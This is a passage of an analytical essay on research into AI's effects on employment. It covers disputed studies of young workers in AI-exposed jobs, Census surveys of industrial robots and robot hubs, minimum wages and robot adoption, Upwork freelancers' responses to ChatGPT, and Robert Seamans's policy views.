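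Older workers show no such gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, not from more people losing or leaving their jobs. The gap also appears when exposure is measured with the AIOE or with its language-modeling or image-generation version. On these three scores and two other alternatives, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%.

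Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to separate substitution from augmentation, using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards automating tasks. They found no such association for use that helped the worker. The AIOE can't provide this evidence, but the chats aren't classified very reliably. Bick and colleagues show that the software that sorts the conversations assigns too much activity to a few generic tasks, because it usually doesn't know the user's occupation.

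Three results in the 2026 version weaken the case that AI caused the gap:

- **Education.** The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 percentage points, but 9 after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. Adding interest-rate exposure and remote work brings it to 8, which is not statistically significant.
- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020. Of the 30-point relative fall since then, about 13 points reversed the earlier gain.
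- **National data.** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points.

The education result raises the same problem as Rai's correction for cognitive content. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting them because it can do what they learned at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without an adjustment for education as the ends of a range, and describe their findings as facts about employment rather than an estimate of AI's effect.

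Frank and colleagues put more emphasis on the earlier trends. The October 2026 version of their paper uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, and its main exposure measure is again the Eloundou score. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and levelled off afterwards. The pattern also holds with the 2018 and 2023 scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans.

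The narrowing gap in risk between exposed and other occupations tracked the US central bank's interest rate. Exposure after the launch of ChatGPT appears to have a large effect if Frank and colleagues leave out interest rates, but it explains almost nothing more once they account for them.

They also studied graduates' first jobs, using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak job market for graduates rather than an effect specific to AI.

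The two teams disagree most directly about interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate hardly changes, and the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on offices. Frank and colleagues are limited by coarse unemployment data, which distinguish only 22 broad groups of occupations.

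### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Main exposure score | What it follows | Workers | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | AIOE | Unemployment, leaving work, changing jobs | All ages, with a separate look at the young | 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Eloundou, β | Number employed | Separate age groups | June 2026 |
| Frank and colleagues | Eloundou | Insurance claims and graduates' first jobs | All claimants, and recent graduates | October 2025 for claims, December 2024 for first jobs |

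Much of the disagreement comes from who is in the data. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large fall in their employment barely changes the total. A fall in hiring may also not show up in unemployment figures. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who worked in a café and can't find a first office job counts as an unemployed café worker. Unemployment insurance claims leave out many new graduates because they haven't worked long enough to qualify.

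The results also depend on the period and comparison group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data end in 2025, and the gap in the payroll data has grown since. In a study that starts in November 2022, a decline that began earlier will appear to have started with ChatGPT. Comparing office jobs with manual jobs gives a larger gap than comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates.

The choice of score can also change results. Mouchel and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that different exposure measures often lead to contradictory conclusions. But that is probably not the main reason results differ here. Using the AIOE, Eckhardt and Goldschlag's unemployment data show no sign of trouble, while the payroll data show a clear gap among young workers. Since the index is the same, the difference must come from the workers, outcomes and dates.

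A study using the AIOE could miss job losses caused by AI if the index marked the wrong occupations as exposed. But the AIOE predicts AI use fairly well, and dividing occupations into fifths relies only on their broad order, which the index measures best. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result is therefore reasonable evidence that exposed workers as a whole had not suffered large job losses by early 2025. It can't rule out gains in some exposed jobs cancelling losses in others, because the AIOE gives both kinds of job the same score.

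A positive result also needs care, because the gap among young workers appears with every score tried, but anything else that hurt entry-level office work would produce the same gap. A better test is whether jobs fall most where people adopt AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a start by grouping states by their use of Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and least in the states that use it least. But states differ in many other ways, and the ADP data don't show which firms have adopted AI.

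## What robot surveys and freelancer records show, and the policies Seamans favours

Economists do have data on which employers have adopted industrial robots, partly because Seamans helped the US Census Bureau collect that data. He has also tracked how individual freelancers changed the work they looked for after ChatGPT came out.

### Counting robots plant by plant

In 2017, Seamans and the economists Cathy Buffington and Javier Miranda began developing questions about robots for the Annual Survey of Manufactures, which the Census Bureau sends to about 50,000 plants. They settled on three: how many industrial robots a plant operates, how many it bought, and how much it spent on robotic equipment. Testing the questions took over a year, according to *What 'Robot Hubs' mean for the future of US manufacturing*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR. The Bureau asked them for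 2018, 2019 and 2020. Manufacturers must answer the survey by law, so the results don't depend on which manufacturers are interested in robots.

In *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, Brynjolfsson, Buffington, Seamans and colleagues (2023) analysed the 2018 survey answers of about 35,000 plants. According to the Census Bureau, 9.8% of plants had robots in 2018 and 11.1% in 2019. These plants were mostly large, and they employed 22.5% of manufacturing workers in 2018 and 25.7% in 2019. The smallest plants don't receive the survey, so the share of all American plants with robots is probably lower.

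Size matters much more than age. About 3% of plants with fewer than 20 workers use robots, compared with 26% to 29% of those with 250 or more. Plants with robots also invest more in other equipment, employ a larger share of production workers and pay slightly less per worker. (The 2023 paper's conclusion has the pay result the wrong way round. Its regressions show lower pay, as does the follow-up by Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2025), *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments*.)

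The team reads the larger share of production workers as a sign that robots mostly complement them. That is possible, but a factory that does a lot of welding and assembly would have many production workers and a use for robots anyway. A single year of data can't show whether its workforce grew or shrank after the robots arrived.

### Robot hubs

Half of the urban areas in the 2018 data have almost no robots, while the top tenth have more than 77% of them. Much of this gap could reflect where the factories are, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared plants within the same industry. In transport equipment manufacturing, fewer than 1% of plants use robots in the lowest quarter of states, compared with 39% in the highest quarter.

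To find robot hubs, they took each industry in an area and subtracted the national share of plants using robots from the local share. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to industries with more plants. Suppose an area has 30 metalworking plants and 10 food plants. Robots are used in 20% of the metalworking plants, compared with 12% nationally, and in 5% of the food plants, compared with 7% nationally. The area's score would be (30 × 8 − 10 × 2) ÷ 40, or 5.5 percentage points more than expected from its mix of industries. An area is a hub if it ranks in the top quarter on this score and has at least 20 plants in the data. Some areas would qualify even if robots were spread almost evenly, so the large gaps between places are a more important finding than the existence of hubs.

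Hubs tend to have robot integrators, the engineering firms that design and install robot systems. Seamans has visited several in rural Michigan and Ohio and described their work to Singh (2025) in *Robert Seamans On The Economic Effects Of AI*. An integrator mocks up a manufacturer's production line in a warehouse and rearranges it around what the robot does well. It then takes the line apart and rebuilds it at the manufacturer's factory.

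Among 250 areas, those with at least one integrator are 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be hubs. Each extra percentage point of union membership adds about 1.6 points to the likelihood. Even with measures of education, occupations and past manufacturing included, the regression explains only 13% of the variation. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the first author, told SIEPR that hubs also involve "unexplained dark matter".

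These correlations don't show what creates a hub. Integrators may attract robots by making them easier to install, or they may open where manufacturers are already buying robots. Seamans acknowledges that the data can't fully separate the two. The team suggests that unions might encourage robots by raising the cost of labour or by cooperating on training, but doesn't choose between these explanations. In the 2025 interview, Seamans called union membership less important than integrators.

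It is also unclear whether plants copy their neighbours, although the 2025 paper describes the clustering as suggestive of peer effects. Plants whose local industry uses robots most are about 3.5 percentage points more likely to have them than plants whose local industry uses them least, but neighbouring plants may share a customer, such as a carmaker, that requires the precision of robots. The difference is also small compared with that for plant size. Plants with 250 or more workers are 24 percentage points more likely to have robots than plants with fewer than 20.

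### The trouble with inferring robots from industry mix

Before the Census data, economists had no direct count of robots by town, so many estimated it from national figures. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo popularised this method in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which found that places more exposed to robots had lower employment and wages. With this method, if an industry has 100,000 robots and a million workers nationally, a town with 10,000 of those workers is estimated to have 1,000 robots. Two towns with the same workforce get the same estimate, even if one has 2,000 robots and the other has none.

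Seamans says the hubs disprove the assumption behind this method. They do show that it gives a poor count of the robots in any one place, and that the local effects of robots, good or bad, probably fall on relatively few places, but they don't by themselves overturn the finding on jobs. A plant with many orders may buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would make robots appear to increase employment. Estimates from industry trends are appealing partly because they don't depend on such local decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest adjusting the estimates for the presence of integrators, but if integrators follow local demand, the adjustment would bring back some of this bias.

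Their own comparison with Acemoglu and Restrepo's data is inconclusive. Areas where wages grew less between 1990 and 2007 were more likely to be robot hubs in 2018, but this relation is no longer significant once they account for integrators and union membership. They found no significant relation between robot hubs and changes in employment.

### Minimum wages and robots

A newer study comes closer to showing cause. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), again including Seamans, linked Census records to customs data on robot imports from 1992 to 2021. The sample covers roughly 240,000 single-plant manufacturing firms, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune report, *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs*. The main test compares firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border,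 where local economies are similar but minimum wages differ.

A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. The effect is modest in absolute terms. An adoption rate of 1%, for example, would rise to about 1.08%. The study identifies adopters by their imports, so it presumably misses firms that buy through an American distributor, and it doesn't measure what happened to the workers.

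Evidence from other countries is mixed. Lichtenberg cites studies from China and Germany with similar results, and one from Turkey in which medium and large firms responded to a 33.5% rise in the minimum wage by using more robots. But Aytun, Akgündüz and Cilasun studied that rise and found no significant effect on robot adoption overall.

In NYU Stern's 2026 summary *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution*, Seamans argues that retraining and help with job changes should accompany minimum wages. He doesn't conclude that minimum wages are harmful. He has also studied China, which by his figures bought about half of the roughly 550,000 industrial robots sold worldwide in 2024. His CV lists a 2024 paper with Qiren Liu and Sen Luo on robot adoption and health there, and an unfinished study of robots at work.

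### How freelancers responded to ChatGPT

In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024), Shun Yiu, Seamans, Manav Raj and Ted Liu of Upwork studied how workers respond to AI, whereas most research on AI and jobs focuses on what employers do. They looked at people who were already using Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, before ChatGPT's release. *Organization Science* has since published a revised version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*.

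Freelancers on Upwork bid for jobs that clients post, so the records show what work each person is looking for month by month. Slides by Yiu and colleagues from October 2024 describe the main measures:

- **Concentration.** This is an index of how narrowly a freelancer's bids are focused. In its standard form it is Σ sₖ², where sₖ is the share of bids in specialty k. Someone who bids only for translation scores 1, and someone who divides bids equally between translation and editing scores 0.5.
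- **Change of specialty.** This records whether the freelancer's most common specialty differs from that of the previous three months.
- **Similarity to past bids.** Cosine similarity is 1 for an unchanged mix of specialties and 0 for a completely new one. A freelancer who goes from eight translation bids and two editing bids to the reverse scores 0.47.
- **AI in the profile.** This records whether the freelancer's public profile contains words related to AI.

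For comparison, the team used the same kind of data from June 2021 to May 2022. This accounts for freelancers who leave or change the kind of work they do in any year, but it assumes that the following year would have been much the same without ChatGPT. Demand for freelancers could have changed for other reasons, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online work.

After ChatGPT's release, freelancers concentrated their bids, moved into new specialties and mentioned AI more in their profiles. More experienced and more skilled freelancers changed specialty less and were more likely to take up AI within their existing field.

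Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives figures from an earlier version of the study: 312,143 freelancers and about 6.6 million monthly records. Established freelancers submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids after the launch, and the drop lasted nearly a year, although total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady. In fields where demand fell, such as copywriting and translation, freelancers tended to move to other kinds of work. In software and data analysis, demand held up better, but many more people began bidding, particularly people outside the United States.

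The two versions differ on whether freelancers moved towards higher- or lower-value contracts. In the earlier version, freelancers facing more competition shifted their bids away from contracts worth over $1,000. In the published version, freelancers more exposed to AI shifted towards higher-value contracts. The published version compares changes among more and less exposed freelancers, so both findings could be true if freelancers generally shifted towards lower-value contracts but the more exposed ones did so less. Still, the evidence that freelancers changed fields is stronger than the evidence on how the value of the contracts they sought changed.

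Bids also show the work freelancers sought, which may differ from what they earned. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, a study of a large freelancing platform, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation had fallen 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs. Competition for the remaining work also increased, so some freelancers who changed fields may have had little choice.

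### What Seamans expects from AI

In the November 2025 interview with Singh, Seamans divided jobs into those that will disappear, those that AI will create and those that will remain but change. He thinks the last group is by far the largest and that public debate pays too much attention to the first. CBS News also quotes him as saying that AI will change "the vast majority of the work we do".

The AIOE doesn't separate jobs lost from jobs changed, and Seamans relies more on history. He regards AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and argues that such technologies have ultimately increased employment. In his January 2026 slides, *AI and Shocks to Labor Demand, Labor Supply and Labor Mobility*, he adds that people move to where demand is growing and presents the Upwork results as early evidence that they are doing so with AI. He suggests that AI could make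 moving easier, since several experiments found that it speeds up learning. In one customer service study, the least experienced workers gained the most.

Past technologies may be a poor guide to how AI will affect jobs. When machines took over old tasks, people kept their jobs or found new ones because there was other work that only people could do. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, growing demand for those tasks may not create many jobs. Seamans admits that new kinds of jobs are hard to study because they don't exist yet, so his optimism rests on what happened with past technologies.

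Changing fields is also harder for most workers than for Upwork's freelancers, who can try a new one by bidding on a different post. An employee may have to find a new employer, get a licence or move house. Even on Upwork, skilled freelancers were less likely to change fields, which *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* attributes to higher adjustment costs. If AI helps people enter new fields, it also brings more competitors into them, as happened in software and data analysis.

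In the same interview, however, Seamans predicted "quite a bit of substitution" in finance, insurance and real estate, where firms may need fewer entry-level analysts. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen, which fits this prediction, though the cause of the fall is disputed. A month later he told Fortune that there was some "smoke and mirrors" when large companies blamed AI for hiring less (NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans interview*, 2025, reproduces the remark). The two statements are compatible, since AI can reduce some hiring and also be a convenient excuse.

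Seamans has long thought that the risks are unequal. In *AI and the Economy* (2019), he and Jason Furman, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, found that people with lower pay and less education were more vulnerable, according to a Financial Times excerpt on NYU Stern's website. By contrast, better-paid jobs are more exposed on the AIOE. Both findings can be true if well-paid workers are better able to use AI or to find other work.

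Seamans gave 10% as a lower bound for how much AI would raise the rate of economic growth, and called forecasts that it would double the rate "wildly optimistic". A 10% increase would raise growth from, say, 2% a year to 2.2%, leaving the economy about 2% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. He took the figure from earlier general-purpose technologies and said he wasn't enough of a macroeconomist to make his own estimate.

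Seamans expects firms to need three to five years to reorganise around AI, and the economy five to ten years to show the gains. The robot research supports his expectation of a delay. Even in the motor vehicle industry, which uses robots the most, only about a fifth of US firms have them. Seamans thinks this is partly because firms must make other investments that they can't identify in advance. But AI could spread much faster than robots, because an office worker can start using a chatbot without a specialist firm to install it.

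Evidence from 2026 fits his timetable. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on productivity growth still appeared small. The same evidence would also fit a forecast that AI will never do much for growth, and it will take several more years to distinguish between the two forecasts.

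### The policies he favours

Asked in November 2025 which policies could address AI's challenges, Seamans said he would rather not regulate than regulate too much, because rules can slow innovation. He gave healthcare as an example, while accepting that many of its rules exist for good reason. He also thinks the United States might sometimes benefit from setting standards before Europe does. In 2023 he wrote a Forbes article arguing that political advertisements should disclose their use of AI. His research doesn't measure the harms that regulation might prevent, so it can't show whether they outweigh the lost innovation, and waiting to regulate could allow harm that is hard to undo.

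**Tracking AI use.** Seamans wants the government to record where and how each company uses AI, down to the individual plant or office. The Census Bureau already tracks adoption by firm, but a firm can have many sites. Of his proposals, this one is the most closely linked to his research, since the robot survey revealed a pattern that was not visible in industry figures.

The survey also shows how difficult the job would be. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with another Census survey that defined robots differently, many firms' answers seemed inconsistent. AI is harder to define than a robot, and employees may use it without telling their managers. The process is also slow. The team began designing the questions in 2017 and published its analysis of the 2018 answers in 2023. Adoption figures alone also wouldn't show whether AI was helping workers or replacing them, which Seamans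 says is very hard to tell even for robots.

Seamans has opposed taxing robots since at least 2017, when he wrote *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed* for Forbes. He returned to the subject in a 2021 Brookings Institution report, *Tax not the robots*. In the 2025 interview he said that about half a dozen studies show that firms with robots perform better and add jobs relative to firms without them.

He also said that these gains appear to cause losses at firms that don't adopt robots. If a factory with robots hires 50 people while a rival lays off 60, a study of adopters alone would find job growth, even though total employment has fallen. Growing demand can also hide job losses from automation. In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) used French data for 1994 to 2013 and found that robot imports and employment rise together because growing demand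 leads firms to expand both. When they separated exposure to automation from changes in demand, they found that automation led to job losses.

This weakens the argument that robots create jobs, but it doesn't show that a robot tax would help. The French study also found that robots raise productivity, so discouraging them would sacrifice some of that gain. The minimum-wage results suggest that manufacturers respond to the relative price of robots and labour, so a tax would probably slow adoption, but its effect on jobs is unknown.

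Seamans opposes a universal basic income, mainly because of its cost. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take about $3 trillion a year, while he estimates that recent major laws cost roughly $1 trillion over ten years. He also sees no good evidence that a basic income encourages entrepreneurship, and notes that Alaska, which pays residents from a state fund, isn't known for its entrepreneurs. He would instead expand existing programmes, such as healthcare coverage and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners.

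The $3 trillion is a gross figure, and taxes could recover part of it from people who don't need the money. Alaska is a weak test because its payments are far below $12,000 a year. The larger disagreement is about how AI will affect work. The Earned Income Tax Credit only helps people with earnings, so it suits a world in which most jobs change and displaced workers find others. If AI left many people without work for long periods, they would get nothing from the credit.
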